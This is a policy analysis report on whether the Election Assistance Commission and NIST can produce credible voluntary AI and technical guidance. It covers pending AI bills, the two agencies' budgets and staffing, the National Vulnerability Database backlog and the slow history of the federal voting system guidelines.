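# Can small specialized agencies produce credible technical AI guidance? The record of the Election Assistance Commission and NIST

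## What Congress asks of these agencies and how voluntary guidance takes effect

When the US Congress cannot agree on how to regulate a problem caused by a new technology, it often tells a federal agency to write voluntary guidance. Such guidance is technical advice or a technical standard that no one is legally required to follow on the agency's authority alone. In AI policy, much of this work goes to two agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department, runs laboratories, publishes standards and tests products. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) is a small independent agency created to help states and localities run elections. Congress established it through the Help America Vote Act of 2002 (HAVA), after the disputed 2000 presidential election.

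Neither agency can compel the people its guidance addresses to follow it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC)* (2026), HAVA lets the EAC make rules only about the federal mail registration form and reports to Congress on the effects of a 1993 voter registration law. Otherwise, the commission can test, certify, provide funding and advise. NIST has no power to make a private firm follow its technical guidance. Whether such an agency's guidance deserves trust is therefore a separate question from whether anyone acts differently because of it.

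### Why lawmakers delegate

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills. According to the committee's summaries, seven of them would give NIST new work. The other three concern AI education and shared computing for researchers.

| Bill | What NIST would do | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act (H.R. 9341) | Write voluntary guidelines for federal agencies on preparing data to train AI models | 29–0 |
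| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | House a center that tests AI systems by voluntary agreement and supports voluntary standards | 29–0 |
| READ AI Models Act (H.R. 6461) | Pilot a standard template for documenting AI models | 35–0 |
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act (H.R. 8893) | Support research and voluntary standards for detecting and labeling AI-generated content | 35–0 |
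| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) | Run a voluntary program for reporting and tracking AI flaws | 29–0 |
| Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9334) | Write a national framework of the skills and tasks in AI work | 35–0 |
| Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act (H.R. 9372) | Develop metrics and best practices for data centers' energy and water use | 34–1 |

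At least four of the seven bills had predecessors. In September 2024 the same committee approved bills on a NIST center for AI and standard descriptions of AI systems, along with an earlier Workforce for AI Trust Act (Hendrix 2024, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). Two weeks later it approved a bill on reporting flaws. None of these bills became law, and members introduced new ones in the next Congress.

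Congress delegates partly because lawmakers lack the expertise to write the technical content. H.R. 9363 would put CAISI, the NIST center that tests advanced AI models, into law, but members left it to the center to define the AI systems it would cover. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the replacement text that members took up, would give the center 180 days to publish a definition, which it could revise later. For the flaw-reporting bill, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST gather companies, academics and civil society groups to define nine terms, including "incidents," "hazards" and "catastrophes."

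Some members of Congress want to leave agencies less discretion. Bill Posey, a Florida Republican, wanted tighter definitions in the 2024 flaw-reporting bill, as CyberScoop reported in *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024). The Supreme Court had just ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and Posey argued that elected officials should set the limits. He still supported the bill, which passed by voice vote.

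Limits on federal power also matter in elections, because the Constitution leaves the running of elections largely to the states, although Congress may override state rules for congressional races. After 2000, members argued over whether federal officials should only support states and localities or should also have authority to compel them. According to the Congressional Research Service, HAVA was the compromise, and it created a new agency whose job was to assist. By contrast, Congress could regulate AI companies under its power over interstate commerce, as it regulates drug makers and airlines, so the obstacle there is mostly political.

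Voluntary guidance draws little political opposition. Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman in 2024, recommended that year's bills to his colleagues by saying "They don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements." In 2026 the seven NIST bills drew one vote against, from Daniel Webster of Florida on data center measurement. Binding rules have met much more resistance. In mid-September neither party had settled on a plan for AI legislation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-regulate," and President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax." *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that later that month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, while AI executives signed an accord on model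 safety with the president.

The near-unanimity in June depended partly on what members kept out of the bills. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted NIST to study how data centers' energy and water demand affects nearby communities. She said the majority threatened to pull the whole data center bill if she offered the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, made a similar complaint in her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), citing youth exposure to AI as another neglected subject. Congress thus influences guidance before an agency starts drafting it, by deciding which questions to assign.

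Bills that clear committee can also stall before becoming law. One related bill, which directs NIST to produce AI resources for small businesses, passed the House in February 2026 and went to the Senate, according to Congress Docket's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act* (2025). But as of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bills not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

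### How voluntary guidance comes to matter

Voluntary guidance can change behavior, usually because someone other than its writers attaches a consequence to it. It does so in seven main ways.

- Incorporation by reference: a law, contract or regulation makes the guidance binding by requiring compliance with it. Federal law, for instance, obliges federal agencies to follow NIST's information security standards.
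- Procurement rules: a large buyer makes the guidance a condition of sale. The Defense Department requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to apply a NIST security standard.
- Certification: an official body tests products against the guidance. The EAC certifies voting machines against its Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG), and some states' laws require that certification.
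- Grants: money comes with conditions. States that wanted HAVA's early grants had to file a plan that covered, among other things, how they would adopt voting system guidelines.
- Safe harbors: those who follow the guidance get a legal defense or reduced liability. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies with a security program based on a recognized framework, such as NIST's, a defense against some lawsuits over data breaches.
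- Insurers and auditors: private parties turn the guidance into a checklist. An insurer may ask applicants for cyber coverage which of the recommended controls they use, and set the price accordingly.
- Reputation: publicity does the work. NIST publishes its face recognition test results by vendor name, so any buyer can see who did badly.

An error in guidance does limited harm while people are free to ignore it, but once a contract or statute adopts the text, they have to follow the error too. If the statute names a particular edition, that duty may remain even after the agency corrects its guidance. Legislators can later add such a route for AI guidance. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, would require large AI developers to retain independent auditors certified by CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CAISI would still have no power to punish anyone, but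 a company would need approval from one of those auditors.

### Credibility and uptake

Credible guidance, as used here, is technically correct, rests on evidence that others can check, and is independent of interested parties. Its publishers also keep it current. If an agency has to withdraw advice because it made users less safe, the advice was technically wrong. If the data and methods behind a recommendation are secret, outsiders cannot check it, even if it is right. Independence is harder to judge because pressure rarely leaves a public record, though investigations sometimes uncover it. In 2008 the EAC's inspector general investigated alleged political bias in the preparation of a commission report on voter fraud and intimidation. Readers can judge most easily whether guidance is current, by comparing the date of its last revision with later changes in the technology.

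Uptake is a measurable change in what organizations do because of the guidance. The strongest evidence comes from comparing behavior before and after publication, or comparing adopters with similar organizations that did not adopt the guidance. Useful records show which machines counties buy, which settings websites enforce and what outside audits find. Uptake has failed if practice stays the same or changes for some other reason. Changes with other causes are easy to miss because agencies often write down what the best firms already do, and those firms can then report full compliance without having changed anything. If nobody has measured uptake, there are no grounds to claim that the guidance succeeded or failed.

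Downloads are poor evidence of uptake, because the people who download a standard include students, consultants and competitors as well as organizations that will use it. Endorsements are only slightly better, because endorsing a document takes little effort and the associations that do so have often helped to write it. Even a survey in which companies say they "use" a framework depends on what they mean by the word. The READ bill would make uptake harder to measure. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6461* (2026) would require the documentation template to be modular, so that users can complete whichever sections suit them. This is sensible for a small developer with no compliance staff, but it also means that a company could fill in a model's name and release date, leave out its safety evaluations, and count as an adopter.

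The bills vary in how rigorously they would measure results. H.R. 9363 would provide a real test of uptake by having the center assess whether AI developers are voluntarily adopting its standards and what stops them. Under the READ bill, NIST would report on the pilot's effectiveness within 12 months of starting it, which is also the deadline for publishing the template. Unless NIST publishes the template well before then, there will be almost no use to assess.

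### Two views of small agencies

Critics argue that agencies this small cannot lead on a technology that changes this fast. Useful guidance on AI needs people who can run the newest models and find their weaknesses, and such people are scarce and expensive. The developers employ most of them and control the models and the data. An agency without enough experts of its own must rely on the companies for its facts, and it will struggle to notice when their advice is self-serving. Models also change within months, but guidance can take years to go from mandate through drafting and public comment to publication and revision.

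Congress often adds duties without adding staff. The READ bill applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations," and the 2024 flaw-reporting bill carried the same condition. The 2024 bill would have added AI systems to the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's catalog of software and hardware flaws, but NIST had already paused part of its work on the database that year. The program's manager, Tanya Brewer, blamed budget cuts, flat staffing and a surge in email, CyberScoop reported. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill on the center, called its proposed funding "insufficient" for its listed duties. He offered amendments to raise the sum fivefold and to lift a cap on specially hired experts, then withdrew both, conceding that nobody yet knew the right numbers.

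Defenders of small agencies reply that outside experts can supply the expertise. The EAC has 68 staff, but its four advisory bodies have 260 seats, and one of those bodies, chaired by NIST's director, helps to develop the VVSG. NIST similarly brings together companies, academics and other agencies, and publishes drafts for comment. Brian Babin, the Science Committee's current chairman, described voluntary consensus standards as "something this Committee is very familiar with" in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*. On this view, a small staff working with outside experts can produce far more than it could alone, and can draw on different experts as the technology changes.

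The same people see the lack of power as an advantage. A company that expects a fine has reason to hide its weaknesses, but it may show them to a laboratory that cannot punish it. Under H.R. 9363, which follows this logic, the center would have no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority, and no government could use what a developer shared with it to regulate the related activity. An agency that issues voluntary guidance also has to persuade users to follow it, since they can drop it if it is bad.

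However, that protection could make the center's work less credible. Under the same text, information from developers would be exempt from public records requests and stay confidential unless the developer agreed to release it. The center's director would decide whether to publish an evaluation. Developers might well be more candid as a result, but outsiders would have less evidence to check.

The two sides disagree about how much an agency must be able to judge for itself. Convening outside experts works well when they are honest and broadly agree, since the staff then mainly organize and edit. It is much riskier when the experts disagree or when one has an interest the others do not know about. Someone inside the agency must then understand the subject well enough to overrule a contributor and be free to do so.

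## Staff, money and expertise at the EAC and NIST

The EAC has always been small, and its size has varied with its political support. It opened in fiscal 2004 with four commissioners and a handful of staff transferred from the Federal Election Commission. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had 50 full-time equivalent (FTE) staff in fiscal 2010 but about 20 to 30 from fiscal 2013 to 2019. By the early 2010s it had distributed most of the grant money that HAVA authorized, and the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members oversee elections in most states, wanted it closed. The House Appropriations Committee recommended cutting or eliminating its funding every year from fiscal 2012 to 2018. For part of that time the commission also lacked the three votes it needs to act.

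Foreign interference in the 2016 election, the pandemic and threats to election workers then brought the agency new work. In fiscal 2025 it had 83 full-time-equivalent staff and an operating budget of $27.72 million, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Congressional Budget Justification Report*. By the end of 2025 the staff had fallen to 68, and Congress gave the agency $23.86 million for fiscal 2026. The president's request for fiscal 2027 would leave both figures unchanged.

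The EAC's duties grew while its staff shrank. In 2025 it took over full management of vote.gov, the federal website that directs voters to their state's registration rules. Late that year Congress required it to provide for penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system, when it certifies voting machines. Brianna Schletz, the executive director, wrote in the EAC's *2025 Annual Report* that cross-training had let the smaller staff meet its mandates.

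Only a small part of the EAC's money clearly pays for technical work. The agency publishes its budget by type of expense, so the cost of its own engineers does not appear separately, but two budget lines give a rough indication of technical spending. Contractors received $8.87 million in fiscal 2025, or 32 percent of operating funds, and the plan for fiscal 2026 was $6.35 million, or 27 percent. These figures overstate the technical share because they include services such as purchasing and travel support. Congress also directs the EAC to transfer money to NIST for work under HAVA, with $1.25 million in fiscal 2025, $1.5 million in 2026 and a requested $1.25 million for 2027. At the salaries NIST budgets for new AI scientists, $1.25 million would cover pay and benefits for about six people, with nothing left for equipment.

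### NIST's budget and its departures

NIST is much larger, with about 3,000 FTEs, but the groups that write its guidance on AI and computer security are not. Its total appropriation is a misleading guide to what those groups can spend. The total rose from $1.16 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1.85 billion in fiscal 2026, but $663 million of the 2026 figure was for projects that members of Congress had picked, many at outside institutions. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell over the same year from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, according to Gates and Szakal (2026) in *NIST Budget Update*. It had been $890.5 million in fiscal 2023.

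The administration requested $729.2 million for NIST's laboratories for fiscal 2027, a cut of 14 percent. Congress often rejects presidents' requests. For fiscal 2026 the administration requested $832 million for all of NIST, and Congress provided $1.18 billion, not counting its own projects. For fiscal 2027, however, the first House version gave the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the request.

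NIST's staff shrank faster than its budget. Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2025) reported that about 420 employees had left by May 2025 through buyouts, early retirement, the administration's deferred resignation offer and cuts among probationary staff. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reported that NIST had lost more than 700 positions between January 2025 and the start of 2026. The Information Technology Laboratory, which writes NIST's cybersecurity and cryptography guidance and runs its face recognition tests, lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, leaving 289. Its director, Kevin Stine, said the limits were "forcing a very focused discussion on prioritization of our activities."

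Losing staff does not always lengthen a queue. One of the laboratory's programs checks that commercial encryption products meet NIST's standards before federal agencies buy them. CyberScoop reported that the program's backlog fell from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, although the last 30 checks still took an average of 348 days each. The program's manager, David Hawes, said that the progress came "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would be much shorter if those people had stayed.

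The table sets the two agencies side by side, using the EAC's budget report and NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAC staff (FTE) | 83 | 68 | 68 |
| EAC operating funds | $27.72 million | $23.86 million | $23.86 million |
| EAC spending on contractors | $8.87 million | $6.35 million | $6.38 million |
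| EAC money passed to NIST | $1.25 million | $1.5 million | $1.25 million |
| NIST staff (FTE) | 3,016 | 3,127 | 3,086 |
| NIST laboratory funding | $857.2 million | $843.9 million | $729.2 million |
| NIST AI program staff (FTE) | 67 | 82 | 111 |
| NIST AI program funding | $51.0 million | $56.0 million | $73.0 million |

NIST's overall staff figures, which exclude its semiconductor subsidy program, do not show most of the departures. They are counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so an employee who left in mid-2025 still counts as part of an FTE for that year. The 2026 figure is a plan made before the year ended.

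### Who has the expertise

AI is the only field in which the administration wants NIST's laboratories to grow. The 2027 request would add 34 positions and $16.1 million to expand CAISI, while cutting cybersecurity, quantum science, biotechnology and basic measurement research.

Extra money may not be enough to bring in experts. In fiscal 2025 NIST committed $38.2 million of its $51.0 million for AI, or 75 percent, whereas its quantum and biotechnology programs each committed about 97 percent of theirs. New work takes time to start, but both the AI and quantum programs had money for new work. NIST gives no reason for the difference, though trouble finding the right people is one plausible explanation.

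Among the 34 proposed positions, NIST budgeted $143,913 or $169,279 a year for each AI research scientist, AI evaluator and specialist in offensive hacking, depending on the pay band, and assumed no pay raise for 2027. Leading AI companies advertise base salaries of $300,000 or more for comparable research jobs, plus stock. NIST therefore has to rely on people who want to do public service, are early in their careers or plan to spend only a few years in government. Those who come from industry for a short stay bring recent knowledge of how companies build their models, but they may expect to return to a company whose products they have tested.

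NIST has some room to pay recruitment and retention incentives, but it has been slow to find out whether they work. In February 2023 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recommended that NIST track how often it offers and pays these incentives. It also recommended a plan for replacing departing leaders and an agency-wide workforce strategy. All three recommendations were still open when NIST sent Congress its 2027 budget, with a target date of September 2026.

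NIST makes up for some of this with outside help. About $5.1 million of the proposed new AI money would go to outside organizations for services and research, almost exactly as much as the new employees would cost in pay and benefits. Its laboratories also host guest researchers from universities and companies, whose home institutions often keep paying them. Other federal agencies gave NIST $113 million for research and related services in fiscal 2025, which supported 357 FTEs, more than a tenth of its workforce. This money keeps specialists at NIST whom its own budget could not cover, but the other agencies can stop providing it at any time.

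One new policy could weaken expertise in a less visible way. Under the 2027 budget, NIST could not use federal money to subscribe to academic journals. It also could not pay to publish research results unless a statute required it or an agency approved in advance. Staff would find it harder to keep up with their fields, and outsiders could have less published evidence to check NIST's advice against.

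The EAC's expertise is in election administration. HAVA requires commissioners to have election experience or expertise, and the four who served in 2025 had made their careers in law, on congressional staffs and in election offices. The agency's testing and certification staff draft the voting system guidelines with NIST's help, and two accredited laboratories test the machines.

In June 2025 the EAC created the post of Chief AI Officer. Steven Daitch, who earlier that year had been one of the agency's senior election experts, holds it. The agency says the job is to set its internal AI policy and speed up its staff's use of AI tools for tasks such as handling documents and analyzing data. Someone who knows the agency's work is a sensible choice for that. But the job does not include testing AI models or writing standards for them, so it adds little of the expertise needed to write AI guidance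 for people outside the agency.

Most of the EAC's 260 advisory seats, which defenders of small agencies see as a source of outside expertise, also belong to election officials. Two of the four advisory bodies, the Standards Board and the Local Leadership Council, consist entirely of election officials and account for 210 seats. The Board of Advisors reserves four of its 35 seats for science and technology professionals. Most of the technical advice therefore has to come from the 15-member Technical Guidelines Development Committee, which works on the VVSG.

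In 2025, that committee's chair was NIST's acting director. On September 16, five of the other 14 seats were unfilled, including one of the four for technical experts and one belonging to the IEEE, the professional association of electrical and electronics engineers. Four of the five were awaiting approval of an appointment.

Four of the nine appointed members then in place were election officials, and only two were computer security specialists. One, David Wagner, is a Berkeley professor whose research includes attacks on machine-learning systems. The other, Chris Wlaschin, is chief information security officer at Election Systems & Software, which makes voting machines that the EAC certifies. Standards committees normally include people from industry, who know the products well, but with so few specialists, fewer members could recognize advice that favors a manufacturer.

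### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

The workload at NIST's National Vulnerability Database has measurably exceeded what its staff can handle. The database is a data service, but the laboratory that runs it also writes much of NIST's technical guidance. Companies and researchers report software and hardware flaws to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, a shared list sponsored by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI). NIST copies each record into its database, usually within an hour. Analysts then "enrich" the record by adding a severity score, the type of weakness, references and a machine-readable list of affected products. Security teams and their software use these details to decide which flaws to fix first. About 300,000 users used the database in the month before April 7, 2026.

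The analysts generally kept up until 2024. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traced the backlog that followed to a contract, though the program's manager blamed money and staffing. The analysts were not NIST employees, and NIST relied on a single contractor for almost all of the enrichment. In January 2021 a larger company bought that contractor, which made it ineligible for a contract reserved for small businesses. NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a replacement, but the contract ran out in February 2024 with no successor in place, and enrichment almost stopped.

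At the same time, the program lost about half of its funding because CISA, which had given it nearly $3.8 million in fiscal 2023, did not renew the payment for 2024. The NIST official in charge of the database did not want to ask for more money, citing other priorities. Leadership moved money to a new contract only after enrichment had been at a near standstill for more than a month. NIST signed that contract in May, and the new team was not fully trained until November.

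The missing $3.8 million was less than half a percent of NIST's laboratory budget, so NIST could have afforded to replace it. Being part of a large agency gave the program little protection, because someone still had to decide that it mattered more than other uses of the money.

The backlog stood at about 13,000 records at the start of June 2024, and NIST publicly promised to clear it by the end of September. Meeting that deadline required processing about 6,200 records a month, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. NIST did not process more than 5,000 in any month through 2025. The inspector general estimated that even a fully trained team with no other duties could have processed only about 5,300 a month, and NIST also gave its analysts other tasks, such as answering email. By the end of 2025, more than 27,000 records were waiting.

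NIST (2026) reported that it enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but that submissions grew 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. The lapsed contract started the backlog, and the growth in submissions kept it from shrinking once the new analysts were in place.

Some of the delays affected flaws that attackers were already using. CISA keeps a catalog of these, and civilian federal agencies have two weeks to fix each one. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General checked 226 catalog entries and found that NIST had failed to enrich 34 percent within one weekday, a standard the inspector general chose because NIST had not set one. NIST says that it has always put these flaws first and that none were in the backlog by April 2026.

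Many of the database's best-informed users lost confidence in it. More than 50 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter in April 2024 complaining that NIST was not explaining the problem. When the inspector general later surveyed the signatories, 75 percent of those who replied said they relied on the database less than before. The signatories had already complained in public, so the figure for all users is probably lower. Still, 80 percent agreed that the database contained information they could not get elsewhere.

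In May 2024 CISA started enriching records, using the same contractor as NIST. NIST did not use CISA's work until March 2025, because its system could not show which agency had supplied an entry. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted at least 21,000 cases in which both agencies had done the same task, which cost NIST about $200,000.

The inspector general also doubted that NIST needed to score every flaw, since most submitters already supply a score. In a test, three of the inspector general's specialists used the industry's scoring standard to rate a sample of 69 flaws, with two specialists rating each flaw. The two specialists gave identical ratings for only eight flaws, or 12 percent. The test was strict, because slightly different ratings can still produce similar scores, and NIST replied that its analysts train for months and double-check their work. Still, the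 result suggests that a severity score depends a good deal on who assigns it.

NIST agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, but its lawyers objected to the report. They called it unfair and incomplete, partly because it left out the law requiring NIST to rate the severity of flaws in open-source software. They also said the inspector general had ignored the surge in reported flaws that came with the rise of AI. The inspector general answered that the laws the lawyers cited generally do not specify how NIST should run the database.

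On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every vulnerability record and began giving priority to some, such as those on critical software and on flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has provided one. NIST also moved all backlogged records published before March 1, 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, to be worked through only as resources allow. This shortened the queue, but the analysis is still missing. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference the same day that "our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

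In May 2026 the inspector general expected the year's total to surpass 60,000 flaws. By mid-November it had passed 100,000, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). Even at its record 2025 pace, NIST could enrich fewer than half of them.

In August NIST asked the public how to modernize the National Vulnerability Database now that AI helps to find flaws (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). One reply, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, proposed four structural changes to the wider system for reporting flaws. NIST is also working on a way for software vendors to supply product details directly, which would spare its analysts some of their slowest work. When NIST does not enrich a record, security teams have to do the analysis themselves or use other sources, such as commercial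 services.

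## The federal voting system guidelines, 2005 to 2026

The Voluntary Voting System Guidelines are the EAC's main technical product. They set standards for accurate counting, ballot secrecy, resistance to tampering, accessibility for voters with disabilities, and records that officials can audit. According to the Congressional Research Service, 41 states require some part of the federal testing and certification program under their own laws or regulations, so manufacturers have strong reasons to comply. Even so, the first machine was certified to the current version more than four years after the commissioners adopted it.

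### From draft to polling place

A new version goes through seven steps before anyone votes on a machine built to it.

1. Drafting: NIST and the Technical Guidelines Development Committee help the EAC's executive director write a draft.
2. Review: the EAC sends the draft to its Board of Advisors and its Standards Board and publishes it for public comment.
3. Vote: at least three commissioners must approve the text. HAVA's design gives each party no more than two of the four seats, so a new version needs support from both.
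4. Accreditation: NIST evaluates the laboratories that want to test machines, and the commissioners vote on which to accredit.
5. Testing and certification: a manufacturer applies to the EAC and hires an accredited laboratory. The laboratory writes a test plan, runs the tests and submits a report. EAC staff review the work and decide whether to certify.
6. State approval: most states then apply their own rules, which may include a second examination.
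7. Purchase: a county, town or state buys the machines.

The nonprofit manufacturer VotingWorks, whose software anyone can read, went through the fifth step in 2026. The third version of the laboratory's report, SLI Compliance's *VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Voting System Test Report* (2026), is dated August 26, 2026, and the EAC's *Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Test Report* (2026) followed a day later. On September 28, VotingWorks (2026) announced that the EAC had certified the system. Stella's *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* (2026) reported that the whole process took nearly two years.

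State approval can add months after federal certification. The EAC certified Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0 on July 7, 2025. The Texas Secretary of State's office then did its own examination of the system, including its accessibility features, and held a public hearing on December 19 before approving it.

Manufacturers hire the laboratories, so the laboratories have a commercial reason to keep them happy. To guard against this, EAC staff check the test plan, the individual test cases and the report before accepting the results. The EAC also publishes test reports on its website, so outsiders can see which tests a machine went through.

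### Three versions and a draft

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) issued the first federal guidelines for voting systems in 1990 and replaced them in 2002. The National Association of State Election Directors ran the testing. Congress gave both jobs to the EAC, partly because the FEC had not kept its guidelines up to date.

| Version | Adopted | First system certified | Time between the two |
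|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2005 | February 2009 | 3 years 2 months |
| 1.1 | March 2015 | None on the EAC's list in early 2026 | – |
| 2.0 | February 10, 2021 | July 7, 2025 | 4 years 5 months |
| 2.1 (draft) | Not adopted | – | – |

HAVA called for commissioners to be in place by February 2003, but the first four did not take office until that December. They adopted version 1.0 of the guidelines in 2005. The certification program took effect in January 2007, and MicroVote, a small manufacturer, made the first system to pass.

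The EAC intended version 1.1 to make quick improvements, using ideas from comments on a more ambitious future version. It wanted to adopt these changes "as soon as possible," according to its *FAQs on Proposed VVSG 1.1 (2005 VVSG revision)*, a web page archived in August 2009. The commissioners adopted version 1.1 more than five years later.

Manufacturers then had little reason to use Version 1.1. The EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines Version 1.1* (2017) left it to the commissioners to decide when manufacturers could no longer test complete systems to the 2005 version. In *Don't Let Voting Machine Vendors Use Obsolete Standards*, the advocacy group Free Speech For People complained that the EAC's 2015 program manual let each manufacturer choose which version its machines would be tested against.

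The EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026) had 88 entries in early 2026, most of them successive releases of the same few products. Of these, 81 met version 1.0, five met the 2002 standards, two met version 2.0, and none met version 1.1. The list leaves out systems that lost or gave up their certification, but nothing in it suggests that version 1.1 changed what manufacturers built.

Version 2.0 was a larger change, separating broad principles from the detailed requirements that manufacturers and laboratories work from. Its central security idea is that an undetected software fault should not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. In practice, a machine therefore needs a record voters can check, usually on paper.

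The commissioners adopted version 2.0 in February 2021, but the EAC did not accredit its two laboratories to test against it until November and December 2022, according to the EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025). Manufacturers had submitted three systems by January 2024. The first accreditation came 21 months after adoption, and the first certification came 32 months after that.

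In November 2025, Smartmatic's system became the second to pass, and a revised Vanguard followed in June 2026. The EAC had received the application for the revision in August 2025, so even an update to a certified product took more than ten months. A VotingWorks system brought the total to four.

The EAC stopped accepting new systems for testing to the older versions on November 15, 2023. EAC (2023) said that existing systems remained secure, and it still allows limited changes to them, such as security patches and replacement parts. Clear Ballot's ClearVote 2.5 was certified to version 1.0 in November 2025, almost 20 years after the commissioners adopted that version.

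EAC staff drafted version 2.1 in 2025, after the president ordered the agency to change the guidelines. The draft was still under review in October 2026, according to *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) by ES&S, the largest US maker of voting machines.

### Three losses of quorum

The commission has lacked a quorum, the three votes it needs to act, for about five and a half of its 23 years.

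| Without a quorum | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 to January 2015 | About 4 years | Adoption of version 1.1; accreditation of laboratories | At least 17 certifications |
| March 2018 to February 2019 | About 11 months | The release of version 2.0's principles for comment | At least 11 certifications |
| Since July 9, 2026 | Nearly 5 months by early December | Any vote on version 2.1; accreditation of laboratories; changes to program manuals | Certification, including VotingWorks |

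The first gap was partly deliberate. The Senate confirmed no new commissioners until December 2014, and some senators said they objected to the agency itself rather than to the nominees. All four seats were empty for the last three of those years. Staff could still certify machines under procedures that earlier commissioners had approved, but only to version 1.0 or the 2002 standards.

The second gap was shorter but came while version 2.0 was under review. The technical committee had approved its high-level principles in September 2017, and the advisory boards considered them in the spring of 2018, just after the quorum lapsed. The EAC could not publish the principles for formal comment until February 2019.

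The third gap began when the president emptied the commission. Donald Palmer, a Republican, had resigned on April 30, 2026. On July 9 the White House dismissed the two Democrats, Thomas Hicks and Benjamin Hovland, by email and allowed Christy McCormick, the remaining Republican, to resign, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026). NPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying the president could remove people "that may not be totally aligned" with the task of securing elections. The official cited *Trump v. Slaughter*, a late-June Supreme Court decision that expanded presidents' power to remove members of independent agencies.

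In August the EAC's *U.S. Election Assistance Commission Operations in the Absence of Commissioners* (2026) set out what staff could still do. They may test and certify voting systems, pay out and oversee election security grants, run the advisory committees and the national election survey, and draft policies for future commissioners. They may not adopt or change the guidelines, alter program manuals, issue regulations, adopt final reports to Congress or hold public hearings to gather evidence for policy. These limits also apply to any AI guidelines that need a commission vote.

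Staff also may not accredit a laboratory or revoke its accreditation. The two accredited laboratories, SLI Compliance and Pro V&V, do all the testing. If one closed, the EAC could not replace it. If one did careless work, the EAC could reject its reports but could not remove it from the program.

To restore a quorum, the president must nominate at least three commissioners and the Senate must confirm them. Congressional leaders of both parties recommend candidates. The president appears not to have nominated anyone to the commission so far, and no court appears to have ruled on the removals. In November he nominated McCormick as ambassador to North Macedonia (Rivas, 2026, *Trump nominates as ambassador a former election official*).

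Lost quorums explain only part of the guidelines' slowness. The commission lacked a quorum for 44 percent of the nine years and three months between versions 1.0 and 1.1, about 16 percent of the time between versions 1.1 and 2.0, and none of the 53 months between the adoption of version 2.0 and the first certified machine. Its budget was also growing for most of those 53 months. The delay in that period came from accreditation, product development and testing, and more commissioners would have helped directly only with accreditation.

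### What the HAVA grants bought

Congress gave states about $3 billion in 2003 and 2004 to improve their elections. Of this, $650 million was for general improvements and for replacing lever and punch-card machines, and about $2.3 billion was for meeting HAVA's new requirements. States used the money for a range of work, including statewide voter registration databases and a rapid change in how Americans vote.

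States received grants to replace old voting machines before the guidelines were published. They had to finish by the November 2004 election or obtain an extension, at first until 2006. Version 1.0 appeared in December 2005, and the first certified machine followed in February 2009. Most machines in the first wave therefore met the earlier federal standards at best. Many counties bought touchscreen machines that kept no paper record, and later replaced them.

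HAVA's grants and deadlines explain much of the first wave of purchases, so those purchases are little evidence of the VVSG's influence. Congress also spent far less on improving the technology than on buying it. It provided a total of $11 million for voting system research and pilot tests, although HAVA had authorized $30 million for the first year alone.

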